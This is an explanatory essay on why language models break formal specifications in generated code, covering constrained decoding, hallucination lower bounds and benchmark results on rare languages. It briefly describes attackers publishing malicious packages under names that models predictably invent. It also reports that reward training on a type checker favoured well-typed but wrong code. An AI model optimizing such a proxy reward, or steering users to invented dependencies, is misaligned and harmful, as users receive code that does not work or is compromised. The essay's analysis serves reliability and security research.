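# Language models and formal specifications: why pre-training does not guarantee correct output, and what can

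## What a formal specification requires and how a language model writes

A formal specification states which outputs are acceptable, precisely enough for a program to check them. Programming languages, data formats, database query languages and the systems in which mathematicians write computer-checked proofs all have one. A compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects code with a missing bracket even when the author's intention is plain. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) points out that one extra comma in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data, may be enough for the receiving program to reject the document.

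A large language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing that includes a lot of source code. The code it produces usually follows the rules, because most of the code in its training text did. *Weave of Formal Thought* (Bouayad, 2026) cautions that "fluency is not formal correctness" and reports that even state-of-the-art code models produce output that fails to parse, type-check or compile at rates too high to ignore. Engineers respond by blocking bad continuations during generation, by training the model further against an automatic check, or by requiring a proof about the finished program. How much these methods help depends on the kind of rule.

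### Four ways to break a program

If Σ is a finite alphabet of characters, Σ* is the set of all finite strings over that alphabet, and a formal language is any subset of Σ*. The valid Python programs form a formal language, and so do the two strings "yes" and "no". A specification is a test of membership in a language, which *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou et al., 2025) writes as a function Φ that takes a string and returns true or false. The set of strings that pass can be much smaller than a whole programming language. For example, only a tiny fraction of valid Python programs correctly compute the cost of an order.

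Here is one of them. It takes a price and a number of items, and adds a flat delivery charge of 5:

```python
def total(price: int, count: int) -> int:
    return (price * count) + 5
```

The word `int` declares that both inputs and the result are whole numbers. Small changes to the last line break the program in different ways.

| Last line | Rule it breaks | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `return (price * count) + 0x` | lexical: malformed number | lexer |
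| `return (price * count + 5` | grammatical: unclosed bracket | parser |
| `return (price * count) + "5"` | semantic: text added to an integer | type checker |
| `return price * (count + 5)` | semantic: wrong answer | tests or a verifier |

A lexer reads the raw characters and groups them into terminals, the basic symbols of the language: the word `return`, a bracket, a name, a number. A regular expression, which is a pattern such as `[0-9]+` for "one or more digits", defines each class of terminal, and the lexer normally takes the longest stretch of text that fits. The characters `0x` announce a number in base sixteen. With no digit after them, Python's lexer stops with an error. (Compiler writers usually call terminals "tokens", an unlucky clash with the language-model sense of that word.)

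The parser takes the sequence of terminals and tries to arrange it into a tree. Its rules form a grammar, most often a context-free grammar, in which each rule says what a construct may consist of. Bhat and colleagues use a small one for sums:

```
E ::= A | A + E
A ::= N | ( E )
```

A sum E is either a single item A, or an item followed by a plus sign and another sum. An item is a number N or a sum in brackets. A string belongs to the language if it can be produced by starting from E and replacing constructs according to their rules until only terminals remain. These rules can produce `1+2` and `(1+2)+3`, but never an opening bracket without a matching closing bracket. Python's grammar is much longer, but `return (price * count + 5` is invalid for the same reason, even though every terminal in it is valid.

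A type checker works on the tree that the parser builds. *AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) traces the expression `(5 + 2.3) + "oops"` from its leaves upward. The whole number 5 plus the decimal 2.3 gives a decimal, but a decimal plus a piece of text has no valid type in the paper's example language, so the checker rejects the expression. The grammar alone cannot do this, because it allows a quoted string wherever it allows a number. The checker also looks up every name in a symbol table, which lists the names the program has declared and their types, whereas a grammar requires only that some name appear in that position. For Python, a separate type checker called mypy reports an attempt to add text and a number without running the program. Other languages build the check into the compiler. The official guide to the Rust compiler, in its *Overview of the compiler*, describes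 a lexer that feeds a parser, whose tree is simplified before type checking.

None of these tools detects the error in `price * (count + 5)`. The expression is well formed and its types agree, but for two items at a price of 3 it returns 21, when the customer owes 11. A test that compares `total(3, 2)` with 11 exposes the error, but a test on `total(1, 2)` does not, because the correct and incorrect formulas give the same result whenever the price is 1. Tests check only the inputs they run. A verifier can cover every input by proving that the program meets its specification, but only if someone has written down what `total` should return.

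Some rules about behaviour apply whatever the task. Maghera and colleagues give a two-statement fragment of C that reserves memory for an integer and then stores `16 / num` there. The fragment parses and type-checks, but it divides by zero if `num` is 0 and writes through an invalid address if the memory request failed.

Passing the type checker is weak evidence that a program is correct. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran several open models on 159 small programming problems in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. With no constraint on generation and little randomness, Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024, wrote code that compiled 91.8% of the time and passed all the tests 35.7% of the time. So at least 56% of its programs compiled but failed a test, the same kind of error as `price * (count + 5)`. Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger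 model from the same year, wrote code that compiled 98.1% of the time and passed all the tests 82.3% of the time.

### How a model generates text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or several symbols in a row. Tokens do not always match single characters or a grammar's terminals, which makes the grammar hard to enforce. For example, the string `12` might be one token or the two tokens `1` and `2`, and the token `)+` contains two terminals.

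Given a prefix, the model computes a score ℓ(v) for every token v in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w.

The exponential of a finite number is always greater than zero, so every token receives some probability, including tokens that would break the program. After `return (price * count) +`, a good model puts nearly all the probability on `5` but still gives a tiny, nonzero probability to `)`, which can never be correct there.

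Software around the model then picks a token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or reaches a limit on tokens or time. Researchers call this loop decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, sampling almost always picks the most probable token, while higher values make unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Two common variants discard the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold p. Both remove tokens by rank without checking whether they are valid, so they can keep an invalid token and discard a valid one.

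The scores come from training. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token across a large body of text. Its loss on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. (With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 for a probability of 0.99.) The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss, without using a lexer, parser or type checker. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) points out that this objective does not directly measure how far a model satisfies semantic constraints. Training still helps indirectly because most real code works, so raising its probability tends to raise the probability of valid code.

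According to the same work, a token's probability should not be read as the probability that it is valid. The model divides probability among all the possible next tokens. Just after `return`, for example, it might give `price` a probability of 0.3 only because `count`, `5` and an opening bracket would be equally valid.

Post-training covers everything after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates whole outputs, something scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. If a type checker or a set of tests does the scoring, the specification enters training directly. Biagiola and colleagues tried this on two of their models, with a reward of 1 for each solution that passed a type checker and 0 for each that failed. Without any blocking during generation, the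 share of solutions that passed rose from 72% to 92%, so 8% still failed. Gemma-2-2B also passed the tests somewhat less often afterwards, which the researchers attributed to a reward that favoured well-typed code whether or not it did the right thing.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, distinguish methods by whether they can exclude a token entirely. Prompting and fine-tuning change the probabilities of tokens, but only masking makes a token impossible to sample.

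### Blocking tokens during generation

Masking is the core of constrained decoding, which adds a checker to the loop. The model itself stays as it was. At each position:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
2. The checker tests each candidate token: can the text so far, with this token added, still grow into an acceptable output?
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that fails the test to zero.
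4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they again add up to 1.
5. It chooses a token by whatever method it would otherwise have used.

Suppose the model is writing in the grammar of sums and its output so far is `1`. The model gives `+` a probability of 0.5, `)` 0.3, `2` 0.15 and the end token 0.05. The checker allows `+` because `1+` can become `1+2`, `2` because `12` is a number, and the end token because `1` alone is a complete sum. It blocks `)` because there is no open bracket to close. The probabilities of the three allowed tokens total 0.7, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. If the output so far were `(1`, the checker would allow `)` and block the end token.

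Testing the entire vocabulary at every position takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) observe in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that modern models mostly generate correct code anyway. Their decoder draws a token, tests it, and draws another only if the first one fails. In their setting, where the constraint changes constantly, this ran more than three times as fast as two methods that compile the permitted tokens into a table. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that under greedy decoding, masked and unmasked generation produce the same tokens up to the first one that the mask would reject, given identical scores and a fixed way of breaking ties. A system that decodes greedily can therefore generate without a mask, check the result, and start masking only from the first violation.

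The test in step 2 is whether the text is a viable prefix, which is a partial output that can still be completed into an acceptable one. Formally, a string w is viable for a language L if wu belongs to L for some string u. A prefix can be viable without being correct as it stands, and this difference matters a good deal for semantic rules. Under a rule against adding text to numbers, `1 + myString` is wrong as a finished expression, but Nagy and colleagues note that it is acceptable as a prefix because it can still become `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) defines the permitted tokens in the same way. After a prefix x, a token v is valid if xvy belongs to L for some string y.

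A checker can get this wrong in two directions. It is sound if it never allows a token that leads out of the acceptable outputs, and complete if it never blocks a token that leads to one. With the sums again:

- After `1`, a checker that allows `)` is not sound, since nothing that begins `1)` is a sum.
- After `1`, a checker that blocks `+` is not complete, since `1+2` is a sum.

It is easy to make a checker complete or sound if it doesn't have to be both. A checker that allows every string is complete but rules nothing out. Permitting only the string `1` makes a checker sound, but it is then nearly useless because it rejects almost all valid output.

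A sound checker that also tests correctly before the end token guarantees that every finished output is acceptable. If the checker is also complete, any valid output that the model would have generated without the constraint also comes out with it. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) calls its complete algorithm minimally invasive for this reason. An incomplete checker sometimes blocks correct code that the model was about to write and forces it to write something else. Even a checker that is both sound and complete can change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, since *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) shows that masking token by token is not generally equivalent to keeping only the model's valid outputs.

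For context-free grammars, checkers can be both sound and complete. For semantic rules, Nagy and colleagues explain that deciding whether a prefix has any valid completion is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. This holds even for rules that are easy to check on a finished program, so designers have to approximate. One option is to use a checker that is too permissive during generation, then run the full test on the finished text. Any text that passes meets the specification, but some runs will reach a dead end and produce nothing.

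A viable prefix can also become a dead end if completing it takes more tokens than the budget has left, and plain masking does not prevent this. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* solves the problem by always keeping one known completion in reserve and departing from it only for a token that has its own completion short enough to fit. Without a safeguard like this, the guarantee covers only the outputs that finish.

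### A high success rate and a guarantee

A success rate is an average over some collection of inputs and runs, whereas a guarantee holds for every finished output, including those on inputs that nobody measured. If a model's output is valid 99.9% of the time, the failures hardly matter to a programmer who asks it for twenty functions a day and reads each one, because an invalid function turns up every couple of months and the compiler points to the line. Li and colleagues say that imperfect code may be tolerable during development with a human overseeing it. But the same model in a service that makes 10,000 calls a day would fail about ten times daily.

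Some generated code also now runs without human review, so no one corrects a malformed command first. Li and colleagues consider robots and video games that generate code and run it immediately, with no programmer there to fix it. According to Zhang and colleagues, agents and serving systems increasingly compile or execute generated code without anyone checking it line by line.

Averages are least informative when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker can look for cases that fail and use them repeatedly. For example, models sometimes invent names of software packages, and Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that these names recur predictably enough for attackers to exploit. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for a program to install it. A low average rate of invention does not prevent this attack, which needs only one name that comes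 up reliably.

If a fast and exact test exists for finished outputs, a system can guarantee that its output passes without masking, and often more efficiently. It generates freely, discards whatever fails and tries again. At a 95% pass rate, this takes about 1.05 attempts on average, and the accepted outputs are as certain to pass the test as masked ones. I expect this to be good enough for JSON or a compiler check on a short program in most offline work.

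However, retrying works only if failures vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that a strong model, writing in a little-known language for programming graphics chips, used the same wrong type name in every sample. A hundred more attempts would probably have repeated the error.

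## A theorem on the errors that training on text leaves

A base model is one that has only been pre-trained. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that even if the training text contained no mistakes, a base model that faithfully reproduced its statistics would make errors wherever the text gives too little basis for telling valid outputs from invalid ones. A base model may also write broken code because it is too small or has seen too little text, but a larger model would eventually stop making those mistakes. The paper is mainly about hallucinations, which are plausible false statements, but the proof works for any division of outputs into valid and invalid, including the one that a formal specification makes.

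### Producing valid output and judging it

The plausible outputs form a finite set, divided into a set V of valid outputs and a set E of errors. The validity question is whether a single output is valid. To test how well a classifier answers it, each test output is drawn with probability 1/2 from the distribution that the training text came from, which contains only valid outputs, and otherwise from E, with every error equally likely. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"), is the share of draws that the classifier gets wrong.

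Any language model can act as such a classifier. Compute the probability that the model gives to the output, and answer "yes" if it is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "no" otherwise. If err is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes freely, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more invalid outputs than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Let A be the set of outputs to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference between the total probability of A under the model and under the training distribution. When the model answers prompts, the same bound holds with |V|/|E| replaced by the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses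 to any prompt.

The proof treats the outputs above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts. Each one adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, because the coin lands on tails half the time and each error is then chosen with probability 1/|E|. The model generates that error with probability greater than 1/|E|, so the error adds more than twice as much to err.

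Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid outputs it rejects. If these make up a share q of the training distribution, they add q/2 to err_iiv, and the model must put a total probability of at least q − δ below the threshold. At most |V| valid outputs lie there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors below the threshold have a total probability of at least q − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding this to the probability of errors above the threshold gives the bound.

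The bound is informative only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of every output in A by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s has size δ. If δ is not zero, changing s slightly would lower the loss, and training should find that change if the model is flexible enough to make it.

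Suppose users ask a base model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often. The training text gave 800 of the dates, and the model reproduces those perfectly. For each of the other 200 people, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", though the latter never appears in the training distribution. The ratio |V|/|E| is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. Assume that none of the 200 was born on 1 January.

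| Model's answer for the 200 | Actual error rate | 2 · err_iiv | δ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a random date | 19.9% | 20% | 0 | 19.5% |
| always 1 January | 20% | 20.1% | 20% | below zero |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 20% | 20% | below zero |

Pre-training favours guessing a random date. That policy gives the right answer a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 5.9, whereas the other two policies give it a probability of zero, for an infinite loss. Pre-training therefore moves the model towards the only policy in the table that the bound applies to, even though answering "I don't know" would avoid every error.

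### Common syntax and rare names

Common syntax is easy to judge because the same few rules apply everywhere. Anyone who has read a lot of Java can reject a method with a missing bracket, even if they have never seen that method before. For such syntax, err_iiv is close to zero, so the right-hand side of the bound is zero or negative and the theorem does not imply any errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, distinguish one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. A lower bound of zero still allows errors, however, so it does not establish how often a particular model breaks the rules of syntax.

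A model can also fail on a rule with no exceptions because its design cannot represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two and was dominant in the 1980s and 1990s. Their example involves pronouns, but sums show the same problem. A closing bracket can follow `(1+2` but not `1+2`, while the text can end after `1+2` but not after `(1+2`. The last two symbols are `+` and `2` in both cases, so a trigram model must make the same prediction for both. If it can only choose between closing the bracket and ending the text, and the two prefixes are equally common, it is wrong half the time. Current models avoid this problem because they use the whole prefix, but splitting text into tokens can still obscure the characters that a lexical rule depends on. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten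 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

The names in a rarely used library are much more like birthdays. Python's grammar allows `read_table`, `load_table` and `from_table` equally, and only the library's author decided which of them exists. For facts of this kind, where each answer is random and independent of the others, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that supply a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With N training examples, the error rate is at least

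singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%, where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing: if many facts turned up only once in a sample, there are probably many more that never turned up. The bound needs a great deal of data, since the term with N in it is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.015 for a hundred million. It is also nearly tight. An algorithm that memorises what it has seen and answers uniformly at random elsewhere has an error rate very close to the singleton rate.

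The bound is too pessimistic for many libraries because programmers choose names by convention, not at random. A model that has seen a thousand libraries with a `read_` function will often be right about the next one. It is most likely to be wrong where a library departs from the convention. Measured failures in rare programming languages broadly match this account's predictions, including the wrong type name that Zhang and colleagues found in every sample.

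Semantic rules can also be hard to judge because of the computation involved. Kalai and colleagues apply their theorem to requests to decrypt a message. The right answer is fully determined, but no practical algorithm can find it, so more training text would not help.

### New outputs and minimum error rates

Almost every program a user asks for is new, meaning that no training document contains exactly that program. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how often a model's new outputs must be false, without assuming that the model is calibrated. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the set of statements absent from the training data. With a probability of at least 1 − ε, the share of outputs that are false is at least the share that are new, multiplied by 1 − K/(ε|U|). If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, then with 95%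 probability at least 98% of the model's new outputs are false.

This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for grammar, since someone who has learned the rules for sums can tell that `(7+31)+4` is valid and `)7+(` is not without having seen either. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on outputs might reduce errors while still letting the model produce new outputs. For code, compilers and tests can supply that feedback.

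A separate line of theory allows the learner to use regularities. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced it in 2024 as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, the learner must produce a string from the same language that the opponent has not revealed, and it succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed on every countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

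Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the learner keep making errors forever and measure its long-run error rate. For every rate above zero, up to 100%, they construct a collection that a learner can generate at that rate but no lower. For one collection, the opponent can stop any given learner from ever producing a correct string.

These minimum rates do not carry over to formal specifications, because all of those collections are uncountable. A grammar is a finite piece of text, so the collection of all possible grammars is countable, as is the collection of all programs that check outputs. In principle, examples alone are therefore enough to learn to generate valid strings from any infinite formal language. However, the result puts no limit on when the last error occurs, and the learner may succeed by producing only a vanishing fraction of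 the language, such as `1+1`, `1+1+1` and ever longer sums of ones. It also concerns an idealised learner and does not show that pre-training a language model would have the same effect.

### Zero probability and compounding errors

One common, shorter argument that language models cannot be reliable concerns the softmax, the formula that produces a model's token probabilities. The softmax never gives a token zero probability, so sampling can always produce an invalid token. This is true, but the probability could be one in a trillion. Top-k and top-p sampling also discard most unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding goes wrong only if an invalid token has the highest score, and the formula gives no reason to expect that.

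The other argument is that small errors compound. If each token has a 0.01% chance of ruining the output, then an output of 1,000 tokens fails with probability

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

and one of 10,000 tokens fails 63% of the time. Formal languages are especially exposed to this because no continuation can rescue a prefix that has stopped being viable, whereas a writer of prose can correct a bad sentence in the next one.

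The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, but real errors cluster. A model that gets a function's name wrong tends to use the wrong name again later, and it is much more likely to make an error when introducing an unfamiliar name than when ending a line with a semicolon. Suppose that on average 0.01% of tokens are wrong, which is 0.1 wrong tokens per output. If wrong tokens always came in groups of ten within the same output, only 1% of outputs would be faulty. The same average is consistent with anything from 0.01% of outputs being faulty, if every token in those outputs is wrong, to 10%, if no output contains more than one wrong token. Independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case. The argument shows why a per-token error rate that looks negligible may not be, but someone still has to measure how the errors are distributed.

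Kalai and colleagues need neither argument. They consider the probability of whole outputs, so their proof would apply equally to a model that did not write one token at a time.

### Two measurements on regular rules

Before training, a tokenizer cuts each document into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, always cuts the same text in the same way. For example, the OLMo2 tokenizer cuts "Hello world" into `Hello` and ` world`. The sequence `Hello`, ` wor`, `ld` spells the same text, but the tokenizer never produces it. A token sequence is valid if turning it into text and tokenizing that text again gives back the same sequence. Every sequence in the training data is valid, which makes validity a good test of what pre-training can achieve. Under byte-pair encoding, a sequence is valid if each pair of neighbouring tokens is valid, apart from some complications around spaces and the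 like.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, measured how well two of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo2 models had learned this rule. They computed each model's loss with and without masking every next token that would break the rule. A model that gave those tokens no probability would have had the same loss both times. Instead, masking lowered the loss by 0.000291 per byte for the model with about 1 billion parameters and by 0.000208 for the one with about 7 billion. A token covers several bytes, so the models gave rule-breaking tokens on the order of a tenth of a percent of the probability at each step.

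So the larger model wasted a little under 30% less probability on impossible sequences, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The rule is also unusual in that breaking it doesn't change the resulting text, so there is little practical pressure to eliminate the last violations. Whether they matter over a whole document is disputed. Hayase and colleagues cite one study that found their total probability negligible and two later ones that concluded the opposite. Even so, both models still assigned some probability to breaking an exact rule that had no counterexamples in training.

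The other measurement concerns Java syntax. *Syntax Is Not Enough* (Samant, 2025) reports training CodeT5-small, a model with 60.5 million parameters, to repair bugs using 52,364 pairs of faulty and corrected methods. Halfway through the first of ten passes over the data, 89% of the model's outputs parsed as Java. The figure then stayed between 89% and 95%, finishing at 94%, while the training loss kept falling.

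Several limitations weaken the plateau as evidence. Samant tested 100 random examples at each checkpoint, so the 94% has a standard error of more than two percentage points. Some of the corrected methods in the data contain syntax faults, and the parser may have rejected some unusual but valid code. The model also had to stop after 256 tokens, so truncation could account for some of the failures. The 94% may also overstate the model's ability to write valid syntax, because in 8 of the 10 cases that Samant inspected, the model had copied the buggy method unchanged, so much of the valid syntax was the original programmer's. None of the ten matched the reference repair exactly, though Samant did not compile or run any of the outputs. The model is tiny by current standards, so its 94% does not show how often a large one makes syntax errors. The experiment is more useful as an example of the loss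 improving for a long time with little or no gain in validity.

### Where the theorem stops

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training pursues other objectives and can make δ large, and the lower bound may then drop below zero. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Losing calibration does not in itself remove errors, as the model that always answers "1 January" shows. But it permits a lower error rate, which training against a verifier can achieve by rewarding valid outputs directly.

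A model can also avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". When a model writes code, abstaining might mean looking up the documentation, asking the user or returning no program. Popular benchmarks tend to discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten that the researchers reviewed give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which scores software patches by running tests. The researchers propose telling the model in advance to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

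Adding a checker makes a more fundamental difference, because a checker can use information that was never in the training text. The inequality holds for any probability distribution over outputs, including the one that masking produces. But a checker that has the library's list of declared names can tell exactly which names are valid, so the decoder can exclude every invented name, however rare the library is. If `read_table` exists and `load_table` does not, the mask blocks `load_table`. It still allows every function that the library declares, and the model may choose the wrong one.

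## Languages and libraries that are rare in the training text

Engineers use TLA+ to describe how a system of many computers may behave, so they can find design errors before building it. Amazon has used it since 2011 to check services such as its S3 storage system. But only a few hundred TLA+ modules are public, compared with millions of C, Python and Java files. According to the validity bound, errors are unavoidable where the training text gives a model too little to judge by, so models should do worse in TLA+ than in Python.

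### TLA+ specifications

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to write specifications of 26 systems from the plain-English comments in the human-written versions. The SANY parser checked the syntax. Outputs that passed went on to TLC, a model checker, which explores every state that a finite version of the system can reach and reports any that violates a stated property. Twenty-five of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. The researchers prompted these models using four methods, which produced 650 outputs per method.

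| What the prompt contained | Passed the parser | Passed the model checker |
|---|---|---|
| three worked examples | 26.6% | 0 |
| three examples and guidance on each part of a specification | 24.9% | 8.6% |
| the start and end of the real specification | 14.2% | 0 |
| the first half of the real specification | 12.2% | 0 |

The three zeros mean little because Bisharat and colleagues trace at least 97% of those failures to the test set-up, for example to module files that TLC could not find. In the remaining row, 56 of the 162 outputs that parsed also passed TLC, about one in three. Passing TLC does not establish that a specification describes the system in the comments.

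Many of the errors were syntax carried over from better-known languages. With the guided prompt, 12.6% of files contained semicolons, which end statements in C and Java but which TLA+ does not use. Models also wrote "and" as ∧, as it appears in TLA+ documentation, although SANY accepted only the ASCII form `/\`.

The averages include some very small models. The researchers tested GPT-5 only with a prompt containing three worked examples. All 26 of its specifications passed the parser, and 7 passed TLC. The 7 may be too low, because the set-up often failed with that prompt.

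Larger models were not reliably better. With three examples in the prompt, the output of the 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 parsed for 22 specifications, and that of the 70-billion version parsed for none. The paper's abstract says that the smaller model did better with all four prompts, but in the detailed results the larger one did better, by 3 to 1, when the prompt contained the first half of the specification. In the Qwen3 family, the output of the models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters parsed for 5, 23 and 22 specifications with three examples, so size helped up to a point. Each model had only one attempt per specification, and a large model whose output never parses may have a formatting problem as well as a poor grasp of TLA+.

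### Esoteric languages

Esoteric programming languages were invented as puzzles or jokes, and almost nobody writes real software in them. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 short problems in each of five such languages, with the language's documentation in the prompt. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result was 11.2%, or nine problems. GPT-5.4 achieved it in Befunge-98 after running its code and revising it up to five times, and all nine problems came from the easiest of four difficulty levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

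In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts were invalid and never ran. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, but the model often added visible characters. A Shakespeare program is written as a play, and the model gave lines to characters it had not introduced. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15% to 20% of attempts were invalid, while 35% to 60% ran and gave the wrong answer. A Brainfuck program moves a pointer along a row of memory cells, and the model identified the right algorithm but left the pointer one cell off.

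Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to how much public code each language has. They say that models fail to learn the syntax of the rarest languages and fail to carry the meaning over into somewhat more common ones. Their repository counts only partly support this explanation, because Whitespace has more public repositories than Befunge-98.

The same problems later produced very different scores in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which tested agents, meaning models that can edit files and run programs. The agents could test their code any number of times and had three submissions per problem. They worked in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

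| Language | Public repositories | Best score in the original study | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Both studies used GPT-5.4, so new training text does not explain the improvement. Much of the improvement came from avoiding the unfamiliar language. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck code, and solved 79 of the 80 problems. When the researchers forbade this, its score fell to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. In Python, a variable can stand for a memory cell and a function for a repeated pattern, so the agent does not have to track the pointer itself.

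Tools helped weaker agents much less. Across the four languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% with the same kind of tool access. Written advice to generate the code from Python did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. With a small library of Python functions for generating the code, Sonnet solved 64, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7.

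### Gleam and MoonBit

Esoteric languages are hard for people too, so models' low scores in them reflect awkward design as well as scarce training text. Gleam and MoonBit are better tests of the effect of scarcity, because they are general-purpose languages that resemble mainstream ones but are too new to have much public code. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota translated 227 hard programming tasks into nine languages in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) and tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two Qwen models, all now old.

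| Languages | Public repositories, July 2025 | Tasks solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 19 to 22 million each | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,000 to 981,000 each | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 2,900 and 400 | 0–1% |

Success drops steeply somewhere below 22,000 repositories, the number Racket has. Timing adds to the effect because the training data for both OpenAI models ended in October 2023, before either new language had a stable release.

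Further pre-training on the little code available helped most. The researchers collected files from 2,159 Gleam repositories and 262 MoonBit repositories and continued training base models on them, which raised the share of hard tasks solved to about 15%. This works badly on a model that has already learned to follow instructions, because the extra training damages that skill. They therefore trained the base model and restored the skill by arithmetic on the parameters:

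new model = base model trained on Gleam + (instruction model − original base model)

The difference in brackets is the change made by instruction training, and adding it back takes almost no compute. The resulting models solved more than 25% of the hard tasks, well below the tested models' results in Python.

### Functions and packages that do not exist

A model has the same problem with a library it has never seen, even in a familiar language, because it has to guess the names of the library's functions. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which performance fell by 37% to 57% on unseen or private code. It also reports that models working with such code call functions that do not exist and combine real ones in invalid ways.

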